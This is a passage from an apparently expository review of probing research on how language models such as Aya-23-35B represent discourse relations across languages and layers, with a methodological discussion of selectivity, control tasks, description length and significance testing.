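The English-trained probe tests more directly whether anything carries over, because it was trained on no examples from the other languages. Eichin and colleagues call its results in Portuguese (48.2%), Spanish (49.0%) and French (45.3%) surprising. In French and Spanish it reached more than 90% of the accuracy of the probe trained on the language itself. But it did poorly in German and Dutch, the closest relatives of English in the data, and worse still in Thai and Italian.

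Spanish also seems to be an easy target language. A probe trained on Basque scored 46.1% on Spanish, higher than it scored on Basque. One possible reason is that the Spanish corpora contain many examples of a few common relations. Another is that the averaging gives a Spanish dataset of 692 relations the same weight as one of 3,049. The joint probe scored 17 points higher on the smaller dataset.

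Sharing an annotation framework may matter more than how closely the languages are related. The Portuguese-trained probe scored 51.0% in Thai, more than twice as high as the English-trained probe, which had seven times as much training data. About 70% of the Portuguese relations follow the PDTB framework, compared with 40% of the English ones, and the Thai corpus also follows it. In Turkish, the other language outside Europe with only PDTB data, the Portuguese-trained probe again scored higher than the English-trained one, 39.6% to 37.3%.

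Even with plenty of data, transfer to unrelated languages was limited. The Indo-European probe was trained on 85% of the benchmark's relations, but scored only 30.6% in Thai, 34.7% in Turkish and 39.0% in Chinese. The joint probe, which was also trained on examples from these languages, scored 83.4%, 53.8% and 62.6%. Most of its success in Thai therefore depends on Thai examples.

### Which relations the probe confuses

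Eichin and colleagues published the counts behind the joint probe's errors. The percentages below follow from them.

| Relation | Test examples | Correct | Most frequent wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTRIBUTION | 864 | 91% | ELABORATION (4%) |
| TOPIC-COMMENT | 828 | 74% | EVALUATION (7%) |
| ELABORATION | 6,830 | 73% | STRUCTURING (6%) |
| ADVERSATIVE | 2,154 | 70% | ELABORATION (7%) |
| TOPIC-CHANGE | 2,461 | 69% | ELABORATION (7%) |
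| ENABLEMENT | 1,006 | 69% | ELABORATION (13%) |
| CONTINGENCY | 749 | 64% | ELABORATION (8%) |
| STRUCTURING | 3,165 | 59% | ELABORATION (13%) |
| TEMPORAL | 1,483 | 55% | STRUCTURING (10%) |
| MODE | 480 | 49% | ELABORATION (21%) |
| CAUSAL | 2,070 | 47% | ELABORATION (17%) |
| FRAMING | 1,111 | 40% | ELABORATION (22%) |
| EVALUATION | 1,058 | 38% | ELABORATION (25%) |
| REFORMULATION | 283 | 37% | ELABORATION (23%) |
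| EXPLANATION | 761 | 24% | ELABORATION (31%) |
| COMPARISON | 303 | 17% | ADVERSATIVE (47%) |
| TOPIC-ADJUSTMENT | 40 | 8% | TOPIC-COMMENT (68%) |

The relations near the top often come with a typical word or punctuation mark, such as "said" for ATTRIBUTION, a question mark for TOPIC-COMMENT or "but" for ADVERSATIVE. EXPLANATION has no such regular marker. Eichin and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence that describes mice in the home as a nuisance and a health hazard, followed by "They can cause property damage." The second sentence gives a reason for the first, but it also adds a detail about mice, which would make it ELABORATION.

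ELABORATION is the most frequent wrong label for 12 of the other 16 relations. Eichin and colleagues single out its confusion with EXPLANATION and FRAMING and offer two reasons. The three relations overlap in meaning, since all add information and differ mainly in its purpose. ELABORATION is also by far the most common relation, so it is a good guess when the evidence is unclear. The counts fit the second reason at least as well as the first, because even more examples of CAUSAL and STRUCTURING are mislabeled as ELABORATION than examples of FRAMING and EXPLANATION.

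The COMPARISON label is for similarities and ADVERSATIVE is for differences. Eichin and colleagues write that the probe labelled a majority of the COMPARISON examples as ADVERSATIVE, but the count is 141 of 303, slightly less than half. The probe labelled 52 correctly. When they looked at examples, they found that some of the original corpora don't separate similarities from differences, so at least some of these errors come from the labels rather than the model.

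The probe rarely confused STRUCTURING with TOPIC-CHANGE, even though the two labels often stand for the same relation under different annotation schemes, as with the shop that cut its prices and opened new branches. It labelled only 8% of the STRUCTURING examples as TOPIC-CHANGE and 5% of the TOPIC-CHANGE examples as STRUCTURING. A probe that responded only to the relation should confuse them very often, so this one probably picks up on something that differs between the corpora, such as language, genre or the typical length of the spans.

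### Accuracy from layer to layer

Eichin and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 40 layers of Aya-23-35B to produce the layer-wise curves. The main plot only covers 10% to 40%, so the single-layer probes scored well below the 58.2% reached by the probe that used all the layers. Either the useful information is spread over many layers, or 192 numbers are too few to capture it.

Accuracy climbs quickly in the first layers and levels off at around layer 10 to 15 of 40, at the lower edge of the middle half (layers 11 to 30). Eichin and colleagues describe the best layers as "lower to middle" in one place and as intermediate in another. After that, the change in accuracy depends on the training data. For Turkish and Thai, accuracy drops by almost 50% in the higher layers, which must mean that it nearly halves, since the scale ends at 40%. The Chinese curve falls less. The curves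 for the Germanic, Romance and Indo-European groups stay close to the one for all languages and lose about 5–10% in the later layers. At the last layer, the curves for Chinese, Turkish and Thai rise again.

The curves also differ between relations. STRUCTURING and the TOPIC-MANAGEMENT group do comparatively well throughout and peak at around layers 5 to 15 of 40, partly before the middle half of the layers. TEMPORAL and the CAUSAL-ARGUMENTATIVE group are lower overall. Within the CAUSAL-ARGUMENTATIVE group, ADVERSATIVE and ENABLEMENT do best and peak at around layers 10 to 20, while EVALUATION and EXPLANATION remain low in every layer. The relations that peak early are plausibly those the probe can recognise from layout, punctuation or single words, but Eichin and colleagues didn't test this.

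They also summed the all-layer probe's weights by layer. The sums are large for the early layers and again for layers 30 to 38 of 40, which they interpret as a gradual refinement of the discourse representations. Taken at face value, the sums suggest that the late layers contribute something the earlier ones lack. But the measure is rough. A head whose scores barely vary has little effect unless its weight is large, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean that the head is important.

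### Do the curves show that languages align in the middle?

Eichin and colleagues conclude from the layer-wise curves that discourse representations are "best aligned across languages in the middle layers". They cite a possible explanation, that multilingual models work in a concept space close to English in those layers. Whether the curves support the conclusion depends on the training and test data used for each curve.

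The curve names make the training data fairly clear. Each curve is named after a single language or a language group, and according to the text, the group curves show probes trained on those groups. The Thai curve thus shows probes trained only on Thai, and the curve for all languages shows the joint probes. The test data are less clear, because the text describes test set performance "by language families", which could mean that each probe was tested on its own language or that all probes were tested on the same set.

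If each probe was tested on just its own language, the curves show only which layers discourse relations can be read from. The Thai and Turkish probes, for example, could both perform best at layer 12 of 40 while relying on entirely different patterns.

The scale of the plot makes the other possibility more likely. With all layers, the Thai probe got 86.6% in Thai but averaged only 27.5% over all the datasets, and the curve, which never goes far above 40%, is closer to that average. In that case the Thai curve mostly measures transfer to other languages, and its decline in the higher layers would be evidence that the languages become less aligned there. But accuracies this low are hard to interpret, because ELABORATION accounts for 27% of all test relations and a probe could score about that much by always predicting it. If the Thai-trained probes default to one label at layer 12 and another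 at layer 35, their accuracy could halve without any change in how well the languages align.

To explain the rise at the last layer, Eichin and colleagues suggest that the Chinese, Turkish and Thai probes benefit there from language-specific features, which may be more common near the output. Such features would help a Thai-trained probe in Thai, but there is no reason to expect them to help it in the other twelve languages. This explanation therefore makes most sense if each probe was tested on its own language, but their conclusion about alignment requires tests across languages.

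The amount of training data could also explain some of the differences between the curves. The curves fall most steeply for Turkish, which has 3,762 relations, and Thai, which has 10,865. Chinese has 15,673 and its curve falls less, while the group curves, which have between 25,500 and 190,156, stay almost level. Faint patterns are harder to learn from small training sets, so the same weakening of the signal in the later layers would hurt the Turkish probes more than the Germanic ones. Short training may have made this worse. The layer-wise probes went through their data 20 times, which for Turkish means fewer than 1,200 weight updates, unless the 10,000-update minimum for the all-layer probes also applied to them.

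The curve for all languages can't show whether the middle layers align the languages, because a joint probe may learn a separate rule for each one. Training a probe on each language and testing it on every language, separately at each layer, would settle the question. If the English-trained probe did best in Spanish, Turkish and Chinese at around layer 15 of 40, and fell behind the probes trained on those languages in later layers, that would be direct evidence of alignment in the middle layers. Eichin and colleagues published this comparison only for probes that read all 40 layers at once.

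## Do other studies find discourse knowledge in the same layers?

Studies of other models place the best layers for discourse anywhere from the lower half of the model to the last layer. Their probes also received different inputs and predicted different properties, so few of these studies can confirm or refute what Eichin and colleagues found in Aya-23-35B. Only one, a 2026 bachelor's thesis, compares several languages layer by layer in the same model.

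### Early studies of 12-layer models

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, tested six 12-layer models on English film reviews. Their probe predicted 24 numerical features of a whole review's RST tree, such as its depth and how many Contrast relations it contains. In BERT and similar encoders, the probe did about equally well on every layer except the first and the last. In GPT-2 and XLNet, it did slightly better on the lower layers, and it predicted the features of the tree's shape best from layers 2 to 6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that discourse is less clearly localised than syntax, which earlier studies had found mostly in the middle layers.

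This evidence is weak because the trees came from an automatic parser, and the best parsers of the time got only slightly more than 60% of relations right. Some of the numbers may also depend on little more than word choice. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model with a random vector for each word, which preserves only the word's identity, the probe did better than it had on some layers of GPT-2, XLM and XLNet.

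In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) found much sharper differences between models. They froze seven English models, again with 12 layers each, and trained probes on seven tasks. Three tasks used human-annotated RST trees: dividing a text into units, naming the relation between two units and deciding which of the two is more central. The other four were choosing a connective, picking the next sentence from four candidates, reordering shuffled sentences and choosing the right ending for a story.

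Averaged over the tasks, BERT did best in layers 7 to 10 of 12, ELECTRA in the last three layers and ALBERT only in the last. BART did well in layers 1 to 6, which form its encoder, and worse in layers 7 to 12, the decoder that generates text. GPT-2, the one decoder-only model of the seven and so the closest to current models, was among the weaker ones. All the models got better with depth at choosing a story's ending, while accuracy on most other tasks went up and down from layer to layer.

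Koto and colleagues then repeated the experiments in Chinese, German and Spanish, with a separate BERT for each language. Accuracy varied between languages, but the curves of accuracy by layer had nearly the same shape. The researchers take this to mean that the best layers for a task are consistent across languages. But the four BERTs produced these similar curves without sharing a representation, so similar curves across languages in one multilingual model don't show that those languages share a representation.

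Kurfalı and Östling (2021), in *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse*, did test transfer between languages. Despite the title, they fine-tuned whole models instead of probing frozen ones, and they report nothing about layers. They trained seven multilingual encoders on one language, usually English, and tested them on others, covering 22 languages and five tasks: RST relations, implicit PDTB relations, stance, inference and question answering. (Eichin and colleagues describe the discourse evaluation as limited to two English news datasets, but those were only the training data.)

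XLM-RoBERTa-large transferred best on every task. It got 72.9% of RST relations right in English and an average of 53.5% in six other languages, from 44.8% in German to 65.6% in Portuguese. On implicit relations, its F1, a score that penalises both missed and false labels, fell from 65.4 to an average of 52.3. Similarity to English predicted transfer poorly. Across tasks, the correlation with transfer averaged 0.46 for syntactic similarity and 0.30 for geographical closeness. German had the lowest RST accuracy but did well on inference, so the cause may be the German RST corpus rather than the language. Eichin and colleagues' English-trained probe also did badly on this corpus, the Potsdam Commentary Corpus.

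### Stories that contradict themselves

More recent studies have moved from naming relations to detecting incoherence. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used 25 short English stories, each in two versions that differ only in a passage near the beginning. In one version, for example, Mary is a vegetarian, so her later order of a cheeseburger is a contradiction. A linear probe used only the hidden state of the last token in the sentence about the order to predict which version the model was given.

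The probes were right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The six models came from the Llama and Qwen families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. The best layers "tend to be mid-to-upper", but de Langis and colleagues give no layer numbers. Each of the 50 stories accounts for about two points of accuracy, so small differences between neighbouring layers mean little.

The probes may have detected that a sentence was unexpected rather than incoherent, a possibility de Langis and colleagues raise themselves. A vegetarian's cheeseburger is both, and comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the sentence alone separated the versions with 69% to 88% accuracy. The probes also did better when an event clashed with its setting, such as old jeans in a formal restaurant, than when it clashed with a character's traits. General knowledge about restaurants could help with the first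 kind of clash, but the fact that Mary is a vegetarian appears only in the story.

Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, studied a subtler kind of incoherence in Dutch. For example, a text might say that Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green apple, and that the next morning she "again" ate an apple. The "again" is wrong, but human readers often miss the error because an apple was already mentioned. The texts come in four versions, depending on whether Megan ate an apple or a pear and which of the two she did not eat. A linear probe on the last of a Dutch GPT-2's 24 layers identified the version with 71.9% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

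A probe could do just as well by only counting earlier mentions of apples. The word has come up twice before in one version, never in another and once in each of the remaining two, so the count alone would let a probe get the first two versions right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%. The reported figure is also optimistic because it is the best that the probe reached on the test texts at any point in its training. And since Takmaz and colleagues probed only one layer, the result can't show which layer coherence is easiest to read from.

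They did compare layers by how widely each attention head spreads its weight over the earlier words when the model reaches "again". Texts with and without the misleading apple differed mostly in the later half of the Dutch GPT-2's layers. In EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, the differences were largest in the middle layers. These differences show which heads react to the wording, but those heads may not be the ones that represent coherence.

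### Inference relations in four languages

*Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026), a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, comes closest to the comparison missing from the study of Aya-23-35B. It examines inference relations, in which a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress" follows from a sentence saying that she has an Egyptian hat on her head. Discourse relations are broader, but the inference task also requires a model to relate two sentences. The thesis uses the same sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, with 4,439 for training and 4,906 for testing.

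The thesis compares Olmo 3 7B, a 32-layer model trained almost exclusively on English, with Tiny Aya, a 36-layer multilingual model. Each prompt asked for the label in one word, and linear probes predicted the label from the hidden state of the prompt's last token after each layer. When the probes were trained and tested on the same language, F1 rose steeply, levelled off in the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer, where it was between 0.82 and 0.90 for Olmo 3 and between 0.85 and 0.88 for Tiny Aya. In roughly the first ten layers, probes learned arbitrary labels based on the first noun more easily than the real labels, so information about words is easier to read from those layers than information that requires inference.

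Transfer between languages followed a different pattern across layers. The thesis divides the layers into thirds, and Olmo 3's probes transferred best overall in the middle third, layers 12 to 22 of 32. Probes trained on Spanish or Dutch transferred about as well in the last third, but those trained on English or Japanese transferred worse there. Japanese probes from the middle third worked well on the other languages, but probes trained on the other languages worked poorly on Japanese.

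In Tiny Aya, the performance of direct transfer varied erratically between layers and was sometimes worse than always guessing the most common label, which is odd for the model with multilingual training. Training the probe for two more passes over data in the target language fixed most of this and hardly changed its weights (cosine similarity to the old weights was at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). A possible explanation is that the languages share the direction that separates the labels, but one language's hidden states are shifted along it, which puts the probe's cut-off in the wrong place.

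Ramos Fernandez also compared the weights of probes trained independently on each language. The weights were most similar in the middle layers of both models, with cosine similarities of 0.7 to 0.8 among English, Spanish and Dutch and about 0.6 for pairs that included Japanese. Probes can detect inference up to the last layer, but the models represent it most similarly across languages in the middle layers.

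This supports the idea of alignment in intermediate layers, though the evidence comes from a student thesis on two fairly small models. Averaging over thirds of the stack also hides much of the variation in Tiny Aya. Word overlap partly predicts the label, since 61% of the distinct words in an English pair occur in both sentences when the second follows from the first, compared with 36% when the pair is neutral. Another problem, acknowledged in the thesis, is that all four languages use translations of the same sentences. If a model represents translations similarly in general, the probes will be similar even if it has no shared representation of inference.

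### Why the best layers differ

The table gives the best layers as a share of each model's depth, so that layer 6 of 12 is 50%.

| Study | Model (layers) | Input to the probe | Property | Languages | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | BERT and similar encoders (12) | Hidden states of the whole text, condensed | Features of the RST tree | English | No clear peak |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-2, XLNet (12) | Same | Shape of the RST tree | English | 17–50% |
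| Koto and colleagues | BERT (12) | Hidden state of one special token | Seven discourse tasks | English; similar curves in three other languages | 58–83% |
| Koto and colleagues | ELECTRA (12) | Average hidden state of each sentence | Seven discourse tasks | English | 83–100% |
| Koto and colleagues | BART (6 + 6) | Average hidden state of each sentence | Seven discourse tasks | English | Up to 50% (the encoder) |
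| Eichin and colleagues | Aya-23-35B (40) | Highest attention scores | 17 discourse relations | 13 languages | Levels off at 25–38% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Six models | Hidden state of one token | Incoherent stories | English | "Mid-to-upper" |
| Takmaz and colleagues | Dutch GPT-2 (24) | Hidden state of one token | Four versions of a text | Dutch | Only the last layer tested |
| Ramos Fernandez | Olmo 3 7B (32), Tiny Aya (36) | Hidden state of the prompt's last token | Inference relations | 4 languages | Reading: middle to 100%; similarity across languages: middle |

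Four of these studies provide evidence only about which layers discourse information can be read from. Zhu and colleagues and de Langis and colleagues included multilingual models but tested them only on English. Takmaz and colleagues probed a Dutch model, and Koto and colleagues used a separate model for each language.

Token position has a large effect on probe accuracy. When de Langis and colleagues moved their probe from the contradicting sentence to the end of the story, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points, to between 60% and 68% in the smaller models. The information may have been lost, or it may remain at the earlier token, where later tokens can still access it through attention. Either way, a probe at the last token would underestimate what the model represents.

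The prompt may explain why inference stays readable to the last layer in the Leiden thesis. The probe reads the last token before the model's answer, and the last layers need the label to produce that answer. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) also probed the last token before an answer and found a similarly small decline in accuracy at recognising coherent statements, from a peak of 79% to 76% at the last layer. Aya-23-35B only processed its texts and did not have to give an answer, so its last layers did not need to keep the relation readable.

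How a study combines tokens can also change which layer scores highest. For BERT and ALBERT, Koto and colleagues used a special token at the start of the input. This token starts as the same vector in every text, so any information it holds about the text must come from other tokens. That could explain why these two models did so badly in the early layers. It can't explain ELECTRA's late peak, because for that model the probe's input was an average over each sentence. Averaging also dilutes the signal in decoder-only models such as GPT-2, because only the second sentence's tokens can reflect the relation.

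The percentages are hard to compare because the models have different architectures. BART's 50% is the top of its encoder, which corresponds to 100% in BERT. ALBERT uses the same parameters in all 12 layers, so its late peak must come from repeating a computation rather than from a specialised last layer.

Even within one model, the best layer for probing depends on the property. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 could identify a text's language and tense from early layers, but were best at telling true statements from false ones in the middle layers. Probe accuracy could therefore peak earlier for a set of discourse relations, many of them marked by an obvious connective, than for a contradiction between two distant sentences of a story. This would fit the early plateau in Aya-23-35B and the later peak in the story experiments, but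 no one has yet run both tasks on the same model with the same kind of probe.

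## What does a probe's accuracy measure?

When researchers call a layer the best one for discourse, they mean that a probe scored highest on it. That layer as a whole still can't contain more information about discourse than the layers below it. Alain and Bengio made this point about image classifiers, and it applies to language models too.

### Information and access to it

Let *Y* be the relation between two spans of text, and let *S*ₗ be the ordered list of all the tokens' hidden states after layer *l*. The mutual information between them is

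I(*Y*; *S*ₗ) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *S*ₗ).

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the relation, in bits, before observing anything. H(*Y* | *S*ₗ) is the uncertainty that remains after observing the hidden states. If the relation is either cause or contrast, with equal probability, H(*Y*) is 1 bit. If the hidden states determine the relation, H(*Y* | *S*ₗ) is 0, so they provide 1 bit of information.

Each layer works only on the output of the layer below. Anyone who knows *S*ₗ₋₁ can compute *S*ₗ, so they are at least as certain about the relation as someone who knows only *S*ₗ. This gives the data-processing inequality:

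I(*Y*; text) ≥ I(*Y*; *S*₁) ≥ I(*Y*; *S*₂) ≥ …

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that a model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same hidden states, so in principle the sentence could be recovered from them. The proof ignores rounding in computer arithmetic, and recovering the sentence could be hopelessly hard in practice. Still, it means that nobody needs a probe to find out how much information about discourse layer 15 of 40 contains, because it contains as much as the text does.

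Differences in accuracy between layers reflect how easily a probe can extract the information. Accuracy for Aya-23-35B declines in the later layers, but the information may still be present. Eichin and colleagues suggest only that some discourse information becomes "less explicitly represented" there.

The inequality applies to the full list of hidden states, but most probes are given only a small part of it. A single token's state can gain information because attention brings it in from other tokens.

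A summary of several tokens can gain information from one layer to the next too. Suppose two tokens have one-number states, which are +1 and −1 if the relation is cause, and −1 and +1 if it is contrast. The two states together determine the relation, but their average is 0 either way. Now suppose the next layer adds twice the first token's state to the second. The states become +1 and +1 for cause, and −1 and −1 for contrast, so the average now determines the relation too. The layer as a whole has gained no information about the relation, but the accuracy of a probe given only the average would rise from chance to 100%.

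The 192 attention maxima that Eichin and colleagues took from each layer are a summary of this kind. The model doesn't compute the maxima of layer 15 from those of layer 14, so the inequality doesn't limit how they compare. The early rise in the curves could mean that the relations became easier to separate, or that information about them moved into the few numbers that the summary keeps. A peak also doesn't mark the only place where the model stores a relation, because transformers often hold the same information in many components, as Barez and colleagues point out.

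Even very good probes underestimate the amount of information in a model's hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues measured how much multilingual BERT's hidden states reveal about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) in 11 languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For comparison they used fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. BERT's states can't actually contain less information than fastText's vectors, because they also determine which word they belong to. The probe couldn't learn to extract all of that information from 38,000 training words.

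### Control tasks

How well a probe can extract information from a layer depends on the probe as well as the layer, and a powerful probe may score well even if the model's representations contribute little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this using ELMo, an older language model with two layers on top of its word vectors. They trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each English word should have, then added a control task in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. "Pizza", for example, might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed at the control task by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

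Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are the results for layer 1 of 2:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one, but its selectivity is 21.5 points lower. It was able to memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so it could have reached much of its 97.3% accuracy by memorising which words are usually nouns. This doesn't prove that it did, but its small lead in accuracy is no reason to think that it found something in ELMo that the linear probe missed.

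Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, is the most popular way to keep probes from memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that it didn't help, but that shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did. They conclude that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than they need to be. The discourse probe of Eichin and colleagues has 512 units and uses dropout.

Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 of ELMo than on layer 2 (97.2% to 96.6%), but it was more selective on layer 2 (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. They also ran the probe on a version of the network with untrained layers above the word vectors. Its accuracy there was 96.3%, only 0.3 points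 lower than on layer 2 of the trained model, so by accuracy alone, layer 2 would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

### Is selectivity the right correction?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea of handicapping a probe. Every probe gives a lower limit on the information in a representation,

I(*Y*; *R*) ≥ H(*Y*) − (the probe's average loss in bits),

where *R* is the representation and the loss is what the probe's uncertainty costs it on real examples. The better the probe, the closer the limit is to the truth. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task, because learning the task from the representation is how one finds out what it encodes.

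That is correct for measuring information. But Pimentel and colleagues' theorem implies that the amount of information is known before anyone trains a probe, so there would be little point in measuring it. They accept this consequence and recommend that researchers rigorously define ease of extraction, which they don't attempt to do. It is reasonable to limit what the probe may do when measuring ease of extraction.

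Their other objection is harder to answer. In a control task every word has exactly one tag, while a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. Because of this, a lookup table is the ideal solution to a control task, and selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising. Yet much of knowing a language is remembering facts about words. This is especially true of discourse, where knowing that "because" introduces a cause is both a memorised fact and real knowledge. A probe that relies on this fact has found something true about the model, though less than its accuracy may suggest.

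Later experiments undermined the assumption that success on control tasks is due to the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) assigned random part-of-speech tags to words and trained probes on GPT-2 to predict them, then repeated this with GPT-2's parameters reset to random values. The reset lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with a hidden layer and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe, whereas it should have made no difference if only the probe mattered. Training evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which makes arbitrary facts about them easier to memorise.

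Li and colleagues also tested a third method, in which they trained a short prefix to the input so that GPT-2 itself produced the answer. It did worst on selectivity, at 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8 for the other two. But it did best on the real task with the randomised model, where lower accuracy is better. It got 13.1%, barely more than the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, while the other methods got 47.9% and 38.8%.

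Selectivity is therefore fairly safe for comparing two probes on the same layer, but ambiguous for comparing layers. If it rises from layer 5 to layer 15, the property may have become easier to decode, or word identity may have become harder.

### Counting bits instead of errors

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is almost 0 bits when the probe confidently predicts the correct label, and 1 bit when the probe gives it a probability of 0.5.

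Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the two of them train one as they go. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With *K* possible labels, *t*₁ examples in the first block and *B* blocks altogether, the length of this "online code" is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels of block *i* + 1 | hidden states of block *i* + 1),

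where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *B* − 1 and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

For example, a probe might learn to label 16 sentence pairs as cause or contrast, and learn faster from one layer than from another. For simplicity, we assume that it gives the correct label the same probability for every pair in a block.

| Block | Examples | Probability, layer A | Bits, layer A | Probability, layer B | Bits, layer B |
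|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (no probe yet) | 2.00 | (no probe yet) | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | 16 | | 3.84 | | 7.54 |

By the last block the two probes are equally good, so an ordinary accuracy test would show no difference. The code for layer B is still almost twice as long because its probe needed more examples to find the pattern.

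Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the control task of Hewitt and Liang. On the word vectors below the first layer, their probe got 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on the random tags, so its selectivity was negative. But the code for the real tags was shorter, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones, because random tags can only be learned one word at a time.

The two corrections rank ELMo's layers differently. Description length favours layer 1, which needed 96 kilobits for parts of speech, compared with 115 for layer 2. Selectivity in the same experiment favours layer 2, by 7.9 points to 5.6. Description length measures how quickly a probe can learn parts of speech from a layer by any means, including word identity, whereas selectivity is meant to discount learning from word identity. Anyone who calls a layer "best" for a property therefore has to specify which measure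 they mean.

Researchers who measure description length still have to choose a type of probe, although Voita and Titov found that their conclusions held across ten probe settings. Description length also grows with the number of examples and labels, so comparing Turkish with English would require equally large samples and the same labels.

### Sample size, common labels and the best of forty layers

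Small differences in accuracy between layers may just be noise. When Voita and Titov trained the same probe from different random starting points, its accuracy was higher on layer 1 of ELMo than on layer 2 in one run (97.48% vs. 97.31%) and lower in another (97.38% vs. 97.48%). Eichin and colleagues average over five training runs, which reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of test examples.

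*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recommends comparing two probes with a test that uses only the examples that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose that probes on two layers label the same 300 relations. Only the first probe is right on 40 of them, and only the second is right on 28. The first probe is 4 percentage points more accurate, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, because the test statistic is (40 − 28)² / (40 + 28) = 2.1 and would have to exceed 3.84.

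They also offer a formula for how many training examples a comparison needs. For a probe's accuracy to be within 5 points of the best possible, the formula gives about 40,000 examples when hidden states have 4,096 components. But they miscount the possible probes, multiplying the number of weights by the 2³² values each can take instead of raising 2³² to the power of the number of weights. With the correct count, even 65,536 examples provide no guarantee. In their case studies, the recommended amounts were enough to detect real differences at least 80% of the time, so the formula may still be a usable rule of thumb.

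Picking the best of many layers also biases the reported accuracy upward. Suppose a model has 40 layers, all of which would give exactly 35% accuracy on unlimited test data. With 300 test relations, each layer's result has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 41% on average. The real bias is smaller because all the layers are tested on the same examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Choosing the layer on separate validation data avoids this bias. The layer-wise curves for Aya-23-35B show accuracy on the test data, so the exact position of a peak is not very reliable, especially for a small language. A broad plateau, such as the one from layer 10 to 15 of 40, is less likely to be due to chance.

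A probe's accuracy can look better than it is when some labels are more common than others. One of Li and colleagues' tasks was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A probe with a hidden layer got 87.1%, but always giving the more common answer gets 78.3%. With the randomised model, all three methods scored the same 78.3%.

Giving rare labels more weight in training, the usual remedy for their rarity, can lower a probe's accuracy. In the test data of Eichin and colleagues, ELABORATION is 24 times as common as REFORMULATION. With the same ratio in training, their weighting would make each REFORMULATION example count about five times as much as each ELABORATION example. If the evidence for a sentence pair gives ELABORATION a 60% chance and REFORMULATION 15%, the weighting changes the balance from 60 against 15 to roughly 60 against 74. The probe then tends to choose REFORMULATION,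 although it is the less likely answer. A weighted probe that has learned something can therefore score lower than one that ignores its input.

### When accuracy stops moving

Accuracy also has a ceiling, and a representation may keep changing after a probe reaches it. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer model, through its first 36,000 training steps. Linear probes distinguished sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones like "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly changed.

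Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the hidden states and recorded how much noise it took to push accuracy below 60%. This tolerance kept changing, falling from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. At the later step, late layers withstood about seven times as much noise as early ones.

The same paper reports that most of this was an artefact. Hidden-state values are about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the same noise disturbs late layers relatively less. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to the same typical size, the average tolerance rose only from 13.8 to 15.0 over training, and late layers withstood only about twice as much noise as early ones. Even that twofold difference may come from other differences in how the values are distributed.

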